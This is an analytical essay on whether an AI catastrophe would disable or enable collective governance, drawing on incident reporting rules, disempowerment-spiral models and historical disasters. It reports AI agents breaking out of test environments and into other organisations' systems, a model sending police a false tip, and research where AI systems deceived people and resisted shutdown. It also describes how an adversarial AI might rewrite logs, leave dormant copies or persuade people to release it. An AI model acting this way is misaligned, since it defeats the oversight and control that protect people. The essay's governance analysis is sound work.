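# Would an AI Catastrophe Disable the Collective Response It Calls For?

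## What a deliberate collective response requires

AI governance means directing how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, technical standards, company policies and agreements between states. Most of it is slow and depends on consent. Someone finds a problem, others check that it is real, and a regulator, a parliament or a group of governments decides what to do. Researchers and officials disagree about how a disaster would affect this process. Some think an AI catastrophe close to the scale of human extinction would wreck the institutions needed to respond to it, while others think governments will not act together until a crisis forces them to.

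A deliberate collective response is action that many parties reach by establishing facts, weighing options and authorising a choice, and that they can later correct. Plenty of useful action falls outside this definition. A president who orders every large data centre shut within the hour may save lives, but the decision is not collective. People who unplug their machines in a mass panic are acting collectively but without deliberation.

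### Six steps and who performs them

A deliberate collective response has six steps. People notice that something has gone wrong, establish its cause, weigh the options, authorise one of them, carry it out, and correct it if it turns out badly. For AI, these steps fall rather unevenly to companies, national agencies, legislatures and international bodies.

Noticing incidents falls mostly to AI companies, which hold the records of what their systems did, but they can be slow. A model that the developer Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026, and Anthropic did not detect this until late September, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that AI agents had broken into have also caught some failures, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident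 Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task through many steps on its own. Whether a government hears of an incident depends on where it happens. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report when an agent breaks out of its test environment. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, runs a public monitor of AI incidents for policymakers.

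Attribution means finding out who or what caused the incident. With AI, unusually, it is possible that nobody did it on purpose. In a loss-of-control incident, an AI system takes significant actions that its operator did not instruct and may not be able to stop. Guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 similarly separates control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. As Hoefer explains it, the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. If an outsider tricked the agent with hidden instructions, the guidance does not treat the agent's own behaviour as the primary cause. Investigators need logs and access to tell these cases apart, and at present the developer usually investigates itself. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent external investigation. To establish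 general facts about AI, rather than the facts of one incident, the UN General Assembly has appointed a scientific panel. Secretary-General António Guterres says in the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel's job is to help decision-makers "move from competing claims to shared facts".

Legislatures and ministries weigh options at home. The widest forum for doing so between states is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and gives every government an equal seat. Weighing options is necessary because the participants want different things. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that, in more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first,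 while most other groups ranked safety first.

Authorising turns a preference into a binding decision. National and state governments can do this, as can the EU within its own market, while the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. The United States is still establishing this authority. The White House's task force on advanced AI said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but on 12 November officials were still developing the national reporting standards, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*.

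Carrying out a decision falls to the companies, because they run the models and can switch them off. The US guidance of October 2026 mainly covers this step. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices in five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. None of the phases covers weighing options among many parties or authorising a choice. That makes sense for a company, which already has authority over its own machines, but a group of governments has to obtain its authority first, which takes time that an incident may not allow. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

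The last step, correction, is the responsibility of regulators and legislatures as well as the companies. After an OpenAI agent got into Australian government systems in June 2026, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and announced a new AI safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Correction across the industry is weaker. The EU's rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents with their competitors. GovAI recommends that governments check whether developers have made the repairs they promised.

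Doing all this requires response capacity, which is the ability to understand a threat, coordinate against it and carry out a decision. The three-part division comes from Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt's essay *Disempowerment spirals* (2025), on how a threat can weaken the capacity people need to respond to it. Noticing the threat, finding its cause and weighing options draw on what they call reasoning capacity. Authorising a joint choice requires coordination capacity, and carrying it out requires implementation capacity. Correction requires all three again. A society can lose one of these capacities and keep the others. For example, engineers may know exactly which systems to shut down while the governments concerned cannot agree to order it.

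### A scale of severity

A near-existential incident is an event that kills or disempowers a large share of humanity, or nearly does, but from which recovery remains possible. The closest established term is global catastrophic risk. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the UN's disaster risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) use it for events that could kill at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or alter humanity's future course, but still leave recovery possible. They call the 10 per cent threshold arbitrary and mention that some researchers prefer 25 per cent. They use "existential risk" for events that could cause extinction or an irreversible worldwide collapse of society.

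These percentages are hard to picture without something to compare them with.

| Event | Date | Deaths | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | July 2026 | None | Bottom |
| Covid-19 | 2020–2023 | 22.1 million excess deaths | About 0.3% of humanity |
| Black Death | Mid-fourteenth century | A large part of Europe's population | Near-existential for the regions it struck |
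| Global catastrophe, as defined above | Hypothetical | About 800 million at 10%, 2 billion at 25% | Near-existential |
| Extinction | Hypothetical | Everyone | Top; no recovery |

The figure for Covid-19 comes from *World health statistics 2026*, by the World Health Organization (WHO). Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from past trends, so they include people who died because hospitals were full or closed. Governments reported only 7.0 million deaths from the disease itself. Using earlier estimates of 6 to 20 million deaths, Stauffer and colleagues wrote that a global catastrophe would be at least 100 times larger than Covid-19. On WHO's newer count, the 10 per cent line is about 36 times the Covid-19 toll, which is still far beyond anything a living politician has had to manage.

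No AI event so far has come near the upper end of this scale. Fischer and Presta note that the Hugging Face intrusion led to no death or injury, and that none of the breakouts up to late November 2026 had clearly met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. Predictions of how governments would behave after an AI catastrophe are therefore based on other kinds of disaster or on theory.

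Death counts are also a poor measure of a population's loss of the ability to decide its own affairs, which the definition includes. An AI system that gained lasting control of a country's power grid or armed forces might cause that loss while killing few people at first, and the scale would rate the event too low.

### Disabled, degraded or displaced

The claim that a catastrophe would break the collective response can mean three things, which people often confuse when they argue about it. The catastrophe may disable the response, so that nobody can act because officials are dead or cut off and networks are down. It may degrade the response, so that people act badly, on poor information or without telling one another. Or it may displace the response, so that a head of government, a few generals or the managers of one company act without the rest.

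Examples from Stauffer and colleagues show how much the first two differ. Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,200 people in the United States in 2005, overwhelmed local, state and federal capacities at once. In the first stages of Covid-19, governments remained able to act and give orders, but the response was degraded. Each government imposed travel restrictions and lockdowns on its own, and the lack of shared information helped the virus spread.

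Displacement is different again, because the few who act may act well. But the others lose their say in the decision and, quite possibly, their power to reverse it later.

Each claim needs different evidence. If catastrophes disable collective response, the historical record should show steps that nobody took. Degradation is harder to prove because it means comparing a decision with the one the same people would have made in calmer conditions. Testing for displacement means finding out who decided and whether they gave the authority back. The remedies also differ. Spare capacity and decisions made in advance help against disablement, while legal limits on emergency powers matter mainly where a few people have taken over. A single event could do all three at once. For instance, a long blackout could stop the technical investigation, leave ministers without reliable information, and put the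 decision in the hands of whoever could still communicate.

Expecting a catastrophe may have the opposite effect to suffering one, since it leaves the ministries staffed and the networks running. *Warning shots*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, argues that politicians who realised that a single AI incident could kill them along with everyone else would treat it like a possible war with a rival power, and would not wait for a disaster to make them act. But *Preparing for a warning shot*, from a related forum, notes that acting on a forecast demands more of people than responding to a failure they have seen. Yet the UN's scientific panel, in a release summarised in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

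The distinction between expecting a catastrophe and undergoing one also limits what we can prove from history. A nuclear confrontation that ends without a launch shows how leaders behave when they expect a catastrophe, while a plague shows what happens to a government during one. Evidence about either situation does not settle claims about the other.

### Warning shots and the two thresholds

A warning shot is an event more serious than an ordinary accident but short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger and might prompt action against it. A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by making people more concerned. The forum post *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* applies it to any event that makes a substantial fraction of governments and researchers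 much more worried, which could include a really well-written book. Under both definitions, an event must change minds to count as a warning shot. This rules out asking whether warning shots change minds, which is one of the main things in dispute, so the definition used here includes the word "might".

Two thresholds help describe when such an event would be useful. The action threshold is the severity at which an incident moves decision-makers to act. The critical threshold is the point past which the remaining response capacity can no longer contain the threat. The second idea comes from Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, who stress that this point typically arrives well before the worst damage, while people still have considerable power but less than they need.

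An incident can help governance only if it is severe enough to cross the action threshold and not so severe that it crosses the critical one. With S for the severity of the incident, A for the action threshold and C for the critical threshold, the condition is

A ≤ S < C.

If A is lower than C, there is a range of incidents severe enough to make governments act but mild enough to leave the means of response intact. If A is equal to or higher than C, that range is empty, because any incident severe enough to make governments act would already be beyond their power to contain. Much of the disagreement about AI disasters is about how wide this range is.

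The condition is necessary but far from sufficient. Decision-makers who cross the action threshold may still do the wrong thing, and *Preparing for a warning shot* cautions that people are far from guaranteed to draw the right lessons from such an event.

Nobody has measured A or C for AI, and the formula is meant only to help readers understand the dispute. It simplifies by treating each threshold as a single point. Companies, regulators and parliaments each have their own action threshold, and some of these are written into law. California, for example, has a threshold for mandatory reporting, which state officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet. There may also be several critical thresholds. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt observe that in a pandemic, the point at which nobody can limit the spread any longer differs from the point at which key institutions are lost. They add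 that people will not usually be able to pinpoint when they pass such a point.

The timing of a catastrophe matters as well as its severity. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, considers whether a given warning shot would come before it is too late to respond effectively. Its example is a severe pandemic that someone creates with the help of AI. The pandemic could keep society fully occupied while AI development continued at nearly the same pace, so that the chance to govern AI passed during the emergency.

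People can also move the thresholds. Having companies report near misses, as GovAI proposes, would lower the action threshold for regulators. Backup communications and trained deputies would raise the critical threshold. Repeated small incidents could raise the action threshold if the public gets used to them.

People disagree about where the thresholds lie, and some doubt that the response should be collective at all. Some think catastrophe disables those who must respond, so an incident near existential scale would come too late to help and the important decisions have to be made before it. Others think a crisis makes joint action possible, because nothing in ordinary times brings governments to the action threshold. A more pessimistic group expects people to ignore or misread warnings, even timely ones. A fourth group would leave emergencies to the executive, which can act within hours,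 and let a wider process wait until the danger has passed.

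## The view that catastrophe disables those who must respond

Most disasters leave some people unaffected and able to help. When a flood destroys a town, rescuers come from the next town, money comes from the capital, and officials later hold an inquiry somewhere the flood didn't reach. People who think an AI catastrophe would disable the collective response expect that, close to existential scale, no one would be unaffected. The catastrophe would harm the engineers, ministers and network operators whose job is to deal with it, and it would hit other countries at the same time, so no one could send help. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti came close to doing this to a single state by killing officials and wrecking ministries, but other states still had working governments and could step in.

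Harm to a fairly small number of people and systems could stop a collective response, even if most of the state and its officials survived, because the steps of the response depend on one another. If investigators lose the logs, they cannot tell a minister which systems to switch off. Even a minister who knows cannot agree a joint order with other governments if communications are down. Unharmed officials might also make worse decisions because of threat rigidity, the tendency under threat to use less information, centralise control and fall back on familiar responses.

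### How a threat weakens the response to it

In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt suggest that a threat may be destroying the means of stopping it. This is their answer to the common reply that people would simply stop an AI catastrophe if things got bad enough. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and weaken that capacity further. Their opening example is organised crime taking over a city. The gang intimidates witnesses, bribes officers and gains a reputation that keeps opponents quiet, so it does not have to beat the police in open combat. After each success, fewer people remain who could bring a prosecution.

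A spiral can begin with the loss of reasoning, coordination or implementation capacity. In one of the essay's examples, reasoning capacity suffers when a group infiltrates an intelligence service and tampers with its information. An AI system able to rewrite its own activity logs would do much the same to the engineers investigating it. A pandemic can reduce coordination capacity by making frightened people more sceptical and less willing to work together. A country that needs chips to fight back loses implementation capacity if an enemy has bombed all its semiconductor factories. Some damage, such as the loss of telecommunications, affects all three capacities at once, because people can no longer gather information, make joint plans or send out orders.

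The loss can also be narrow or broad. It is narrow if people lose only their ability to deal with the threat in question, as with a spy in a security service who uses his access mainly to cover his own tracks. It is broad if they become worse at dealing with problems in general. The essay's example of broad loss is HIV, which weakens the immune system so that otherwise minor infections kill the patient. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt found the loss to be broad in a large majority of the cases they considered, though they picked those cases themselves, so this is an impression and not a measured frequency. Broad loss matters a good deal for a near-existential incident, because it may leave a government unable to cope with a harvest failure or a border dispute that it would have handled easily the year before.

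The critical threshold comes well before the worst damage because control depends on having enough capacity left to meet the threat, not just some. In war, according to the essay, a country passes this point when it has lost so much industry that it can no longer manufacture weapons, even though its army may still be in the field.

An invented example shows how this can happen. None of its numbers comes from a real threat. A threat starts at 11.5 units and grows by half each week, while people working at full capacity remove 6 units a week. With T for the size of the threat and K for the capacity available that week, the rule is

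next week's T = 1.5 × T − K.

In the first version of the story, capacity stays at 6. In the second, each unit of threat present at the start of a week destroys 1% of the original capacity by the end of that week.

| | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, if capacity stays intact | 11.5 | 11.25 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| Threat, if it damages capacity | 11.5 | 11.25 | 11.6 | 12.7 | 15.1 |
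| Capacity left in the damaged case | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Largest threat that this capacity can hold steady | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 6.4 |

The threat shrinks slowly and disappears in the eighth week if capacity stays intact, but it grows out of control if capacity is damaged. The last row shows why. Unchecked, the threat grows by half its size each week, so a capacity of K can hold steady a threat of at most 2K. At the start that limit is 12 and the threat is just below it, at 11.5. With damage, the limit drops to 10.6 after one week while the threat drops only to 11.25, so the threat starts to grow.

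The responders in the damaged case therefore pass the critical threshold in the first week, when they still have 88.5% of their capacity and the threat has just fallen. The threat falls by the same amount in both versions that week, so someone tracking only its size could not tell them apart. The responders do not lose the last of their capacity until the seventh week.

If people had started earlier, when the threat was 8 units, they would have reduced it almost to nothing within three weeks, even with the same damage to their capacity. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt similarly want people to spend more effort on noticing and containing problems while they are small, and less on imagining the final stage of a catastrophe, because by then the outcome is settled.

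### The time condition

The speed of the response matters as well as its strength. In guidance on handling AI systems that have escaped control, Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, puts the work in the order of detection, verification, response and recovery. For a collective response to succeed, people have to detect the problem, attribute it, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes irreversible:

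detection + attribution + decision + action < time until the harm is irreversible.

"Irreversible" here means that the threat has passed the critical threshold. People can save time by overlapping the steps. For example, an operator can disconnect a network before anyone knows who attacked it, at the risk of disconnecting the wrong one. A disempowerment spiral slows the steps down, since investigators with damaged records take longer to reach a conclusion and governments that distrust one another take longer to agree. So the response time, on the left side of the condition, may grow during the emergency.

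The think tank CNAS (2026) says the available evidence suggests that OpenAI did not know its models had broken into Hugging Face until about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the intrusion. The delay made little difference to the wider world in that case, but if a harm doubled every day, a week's delay would leave responders facing a problem 128 times as large.

Exercises provide some evidence on the later terms. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the institute ran two simulations in 2025 in which participants dealt with an urgent loss of control at a leading AI company. IST concluded that existing monitoring and response arrangements lagged well behind what AI systems could do. Exercises can expose a missing telephone number or an unclear chain of command, but they cannot establish how long a real harm would take to become irreversible, because the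 designers choose that when they write the scenario.

### What may make AI worse than other hazards

An earthquake is over in minutes, and despite aftershocks and fires, rescuers mostly deal with damage already done. An epidemic lasts for months but spreads at the pace of human contact. A loss-of-control incident could cause damage quickly and keep causing it. Gruetzemacher describes groups of AI agents that compete for energy or for the cash that financial markets need, and exhaust it before a person can intervene. For accidental failures of this kind, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. These are agreed beforehand, so nobody has to meet during the event. He presents the fast incident as a possibility and reports no case that reached catastrophic scale.

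AI is also harder to isolate, because responders rely on the systems they may have to shut down. Gruetzemacher lists what an advanced AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power. To contain it, people would cut off some of these. His mildest measures include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. At the next level, governments close down networks and deny the AI computing power. At the most severe, they switch off power and production, accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent an existential outcome. Hospitals would lose electricity, and the officials running the operation would lose the network they were using to coordinate it. In the terms of the invented example, the responders would reduce the threat by reducing their own capacity. Leaders who understood this might hesitate, which would lengthen the decision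 step. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen food, medicine and power supplies first, so that a shutdown would be bearable enough for leaders to order.

Defenders also increasingly depend on AI to detect attacks. IST notes that Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the intruding agent. Those defences worked, which is a point in favour of AI. But if the attacker and the defender used similar models, a fault in one might also be in the other, and the defenders could lose their detection system when they needed it.

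The right response depends on what caused the loss of control, which is already difficult to establish when the developer holds the records. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental loss of control, which ends once people break the connections that sustain it, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. A circuit-breaker may be enough for an accident, but for an adversary he recommends measures that people authorise and escalate deliberately. If investigators mistake adversarial loss of control for an accident, they may reset the systems and restart the problem.

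This hazard differs from a storm or a virus mainly because it may involve an adversary. In Gruetzemacher's account, a contained AI system might have left dormant copies on scattered devices, or might persuade someone to let it out, and it could start again when the restrictions eased. Human enemies do similar things, so war is probably a better comparison than natural disaster. Gruetzemacher bases his concern on research in which AI systems deceived people and resisted shutdown. Those results make an adversarial incident easier to take seriously, but they do not settle whether an AI system could outlast a determined government.

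The time condition can fail even when only some of these features are present. A slow adversary that nobody detected could cause this, and so could a very fast accident with an obvious cause.

### Losing capacity before the emergency

In the cases discussed so far, the harm strikes while people are responding to it. Several authors think AI could use up the capacity to respond long before an emergency, leaving institutions too weak to deal with it.

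Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, identify seven ways a catastrophe could disable those who must respond to it. In two of them, AI produces more material than people can read or check. Public bodies have always relied on the effort of writing a complaint, an appeal or a comment on a proposed rule to keep the number within what staff can read. AI removes most of that effort for the sender but much less of it for the reader. Officials can use AI to sort the submissions, but its errors then determine whose views get through. The same imbalance affects the public's knowledge of events, because a plausible fake takes less effort to make than to check. In January 2024 someone sent an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters automated calls in a synthetic copy of President Biden's voice, and tracing the source took an investigation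 across several states. In an emergency, similar fakes could occupy the people trying to establish what happened.

Their other mechanisms include people hardening in their views through private conversations with agreeable chatbots, and companies gaining power at the expense of elected officials. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this matters for AI safety because somebody has to decide what counts as safe and hold developers to it. Their evidence for the general mechanism is better than their evidence that AI has already done serious damage through it. Their example of an overwhelmed office is Maricopa County in Arizona, where staff had to leave election work after the 2020 election to answer a flood of records requests that activists had organised without AI.

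Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, considers how several such harms might interact to form a polycrisis, a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. He writes that AI might raise unemployment and inequality until unrest weakened the state. Responding to frequent cyberattacks or new weapons might exhaust governments, much as Covid-19 left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. Wealthy people might be too well protected from the harms to do much about them. Disinformation might leave people unable to agree on what the problems were. Each of these makes the next harm worse. Bales adds that an AI system trying to seize power would need less skill to succeed in such a society, because people would be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response.

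Bales assumes, without argument, that AI will change society slowly enough for people to keep up at least partly, and that no single actor will dominate the world at the start. His argument therefore does not combine easily with the argument from speed. The slow decay of institutions is not needed to explain why nobody stopped an incident that was over within hours, and governments would have time to notice the decay and rebuild if change took decades. Supporters of the disabling view can hold that one or the other will happen, but they cannot assume that the two arguments strengthen each other.

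Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) causes one overwhelming event, with accumulative risk, in which smaller AI harms weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She illustrates accumulative risk with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, surveillance and job losses have worn away public trust, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, rumours planted earlier turn the blackouts into riots, and each government is too busy with problems at home to take part in a global response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

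Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 went from a regional outbreak to a global emergency. The pandemic supports the claim that disruption can spread widely, but it offers little evidence that the damage would be permanent, since societies recovered. Her story is not evidence that a global response would fail, because she wrote the failure into it. She presents it as a thought experiment and calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis.

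*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a future in which governments and companies are all still working when the catastrophe comes. Many dangers become serious at about the same time, including war between states, an engineered pandemic, a seizure of power by one company or country, and an AI system that escapes control. AI takes between six months and three years to go from transforming the economy to superintelligence. At least three developers are within six months of each other, so none feels able to slow down. Officials know how dangerous the situation is, but they have little time and poor information, and nobody has prepared a plan of last resort that would let a president break the deadlock. Each party acts sensibly given its incentives and blames another for leaving it no choice. Then one of the dangers becomes a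 catastrophe, though Hobbhahn does not claim to know which.

Hobbhahn had earlier expected something closer to Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which part of the damage comes from AI making society better at pursuing whatever it can measure. He finds the newer, less tidy story unsatisfying because it gives no single problem to work on. It is his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for the future as a whole, which he thinks could go very well. His story describes a degraded response more than a disabled one, since every institution can still act. It adds to the disabling view by showing how the capacities to reason and coordinate could fail under pressure alone, before any physical damage, and leave nobody able to contain the first serious event.

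### No second try

Safety rules often follow accidents. After a boiler explodes or an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that this approach cannot work for existential risks. Trial and error requires someone to survive the error and be able to try again, and an existential catastrophe would leave no one who could.

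This is a strong reason to make the important decisions beforehand, and it does not depend on predicting how officials behave under stress. But this reason has limits, because the survivors of a near-existential incident could still learn from it, even if they had few resources left to apply the lesson. People can also learn from much smaller events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends managing today's AI harms partly because doing so builds knowledge before greater risks arrive.

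The value of such practice depends on how closely the small events resemble the large one. A company that learns to shut down an agent within an hour has learned something useful about communication and access, but it may have learned very little about dealing with an agent that prepares for the shutdown. So the no-second-try argument is strongest for dangers that appear only in systems more capable than any people have yet had to contain.

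### Whether damage would outrun repair

The disabling view is weakest because it leaves out repair. People repair things during emergencies, and a spiral continues only if damage exceeds repair by enough to keep the threat growing. In the invented example, suppose the responders restore 10% of their original capacity each week. The threat then goes from 11.25 to 11.0, 10.6 and 10.1, and keeps shrinking. If they restore only 5%, it goes from 11.25 to 11.3, 11.7 and 12.6, and grows out of control. A modest difference in the repair rate therefore changes the outcome. Nobody has measured the rate of damage or repair for an AI catastrophe, so an argument that the spiral is possible does not show that it is likely.

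Institutions also have backups. Ministers have deputies, hospitals have generators, and a country with working networks can help one without them. How much these backups help depends on whether they fail for the same reason as the original, as could happen to a deputy who works in the same building during an earthquake, or a reserve computer system that runs the software that caused the failure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, failures may become correlated. Governments could investigate now how much these institutions share.

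AI may also help societies respond to catastrophes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that AI could make forecasting, monitoring and disaster response faster and more accurate, and suggests that it could support government functions when human staff are overwhelmed. Bales acknowledges such effects, and the chance that a dramatic accident would lead to careful regulation, but sets them aside to focus on how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable for someone describing a danger, but it means his paper does not show whether AI would, on balance, leave societies more or less able to respond.

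Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step from an initial failure to an existential outcome needs its own argument. The steps, in order, are a dangerous process, real effects, wide spread, failed intervention, catastrophe and failed recovery. OpenAI's slowness to notice the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, is evidence that detection can be late, but not that the harm from a later incident would spread across continents or that governments would fail to recover.

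Supporters of this view assume that AI harm would strike widely separated institutions at about the same time and become irreversible faster than governments could decide and act. The account of the spiral also assumes that repair would fall behind. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that they have no tight argument that most existential risk takes this form. They reason that humanity now has considerable power over its surroundings and would not want a terrible outcome, so it must lose some of that power on the way to one. They also find it easier to imagine this happening gradually than abruptly. The first reason has some force, but the second concerns only what they find easy to imagine, and history contains many events that few people had imagined beforehand.

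Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt also anticipate the rival explanation that humanity never had enough capacity in the first place, though they think there would still have been an early stage at which people were in control. On the rival explanation, governments would fail to stop an AI catastrophe because they could not see it coming or could not cooperate, even if their institutions were undamaged. If that is right, protecting institutions from damage would not be enough, since they would also need abilities they do not have today.

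The scale of most incidents counts against the view too. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, writes that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life as companies build agents into complex systems. Many would presumably hit one company, hospital network or region, so authorities elsewhere could respond normally. Frequent local incidents might gradually exhaust responders, as Bales fears, but would also give them practice and a reason to repair weak points. The disabling view applies most directly to an incident that spreads across many countries and systems before anyone contains it, and no one yet has a sound estimate of how often an AI failure would spread that far.

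## The view that a crisis makes joint action possible

People who reject the disabling view start from how little governments agree on while nothing has gone wrong. Before the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, governments had only voluntary guidelines for warning one another about radiation, but five months after it they agreed on a treaty. People who hold this view think a serious AI incident could similarly move governments to accept rules they would otherwise refuse, provided it left them able to negotiate. They place the action threshold at a level of severity above anything that has happened so far but well below the critical threshold.

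### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why governments suddenly act on a problem they have ignored for years. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government, he described three largely independent streams. The problem stream contains conditions that people have come to think need action, often because of an accident or a striking statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop and argue over proposals, many of which wait years for political support. The politics stream includes the public mood, changes of government and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Someone still has to connect the three, and Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for the people who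 do this.

A disaster mostly affects the problem stream. It may change the politics too, but it cannot supply a worked-out proposal. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had a similar effect without any disaster. AI became a political issue within months, several governments set up AI safety institutes, and in 2023 a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced a nonbinding declaration. No treaty text was ready, and the major powers probably would not have signed one.

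A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a policy problem. Thomas Birkland, the political scientist who developed the idea, added that such events are uncommon, harm a particular place or group, and become known to policymakers and the public at the same time. The timing matters because it keeps officials from dealing with the problem quietly before anyone asks about it. AI incidents often lack this shared timing. Anthropic took about two months to detect its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, so there was no moment when everyone learned of it together. A harm that emerges slowly through company reports may draw little attention even if it is serious.

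### How a crisis could break the deadlock

The think tank Chatham House published the most detailed version of this argument for AI, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, in March 2026. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that international rules have stalled because of countries' interests, and that better-designed summits would not change this. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to accept international limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models and training methods. Most other countries want the technology and the investment that comes with it, so they are reluctant to impose strict rules.

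Regulators also have much less money than the companies. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026, while the EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. Finally, governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, and so struggle to agree that a danger exists.

A crisis could change this in three ways. It would speed up decisions, because officials who might have studied a question for years would have to answer it in days, and opponents could no longer win by delaying. It would weaken vetoes, because authority tends to pass for a while to regulators, ministers or technical experts who can act without the usual approvals. It would also make the harm from inaction concrete. To a government, limiting AI has a definite economic cost, while the harm from leaving it alone seems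 speculative until there is an incident, such as an AI failure that freezes the country's banks.

This argument is attractive partly because it does not require leaders to become wiser or more generous. Wilkinson and colleagues say that decision-makers would not suddenly gain foresight. But short decision times are also a cause of threat rigidity, so the pressure that gets a government to act may also lead it to consult fewer people and rely on worse information.

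The argument also has a time limit. A policy window closes when attention moves on, when opponents recover their influence or when another crisis begins. An agreement therefore requires that

time needed to agree < time that attention lasts.

Nobody can know beforehand how long attention will last, but governments can reduce the time needed by doing some of the work early.

Wilkinson and colleagues name four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to effective rules.

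- **Framing** is how people describe the event. If they call it one company's mistake, the company fixes it. If they see it as evidence of a danger to many countries, governments can justify much stronger measures.
- **Legitimate authority** means that others accept the right of those in charge to decide. Where people contest it, the response breaks up or stalls.
- **Existing pathways** are the legal mandates, forums and emergency procedures that turn a decision into action. Crises speed up their use but rarely create them.
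- **Aligned incentives** keep a reform in place after the emergency, when the parties could go back on it.

The Chatham House paper explains the outcome of the 2008 financial crisis with a different list of factors: harm to all the major economies, existing institutions, a clear understanding of the cause, and concentrated authority. The lists overlap, and both are reasonable. But with enough factors to choose from, someone can explain almost any outcome after the fact, so it is better to begin with the outcomes.

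### Seven events and what followed

Several of the agreements below came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that promotes the peaceful and safe use of nuclear technology.

| Event | Harm | Main international result | Time taken | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Negligible release of radiation; about 140,000 people left the area | Voluntary safety reviews and incident reporting | 3 to 4 years | No |
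| Ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Loss of protection from ultraviolet light | Montreal Protocol | 2 years | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe; about 116,000 people evacuated at first | Two conventions | 5 months | Yes |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value | Financial Stability Board; Basel III bank rules | 7 months; 2 years | Only through national law |
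| Fukushima, 2011 | More than 100,000 people evacuated | IAEA action plan | 6 months | No |
| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 infected computers; about $8 billion in losses | Very little | None | No |
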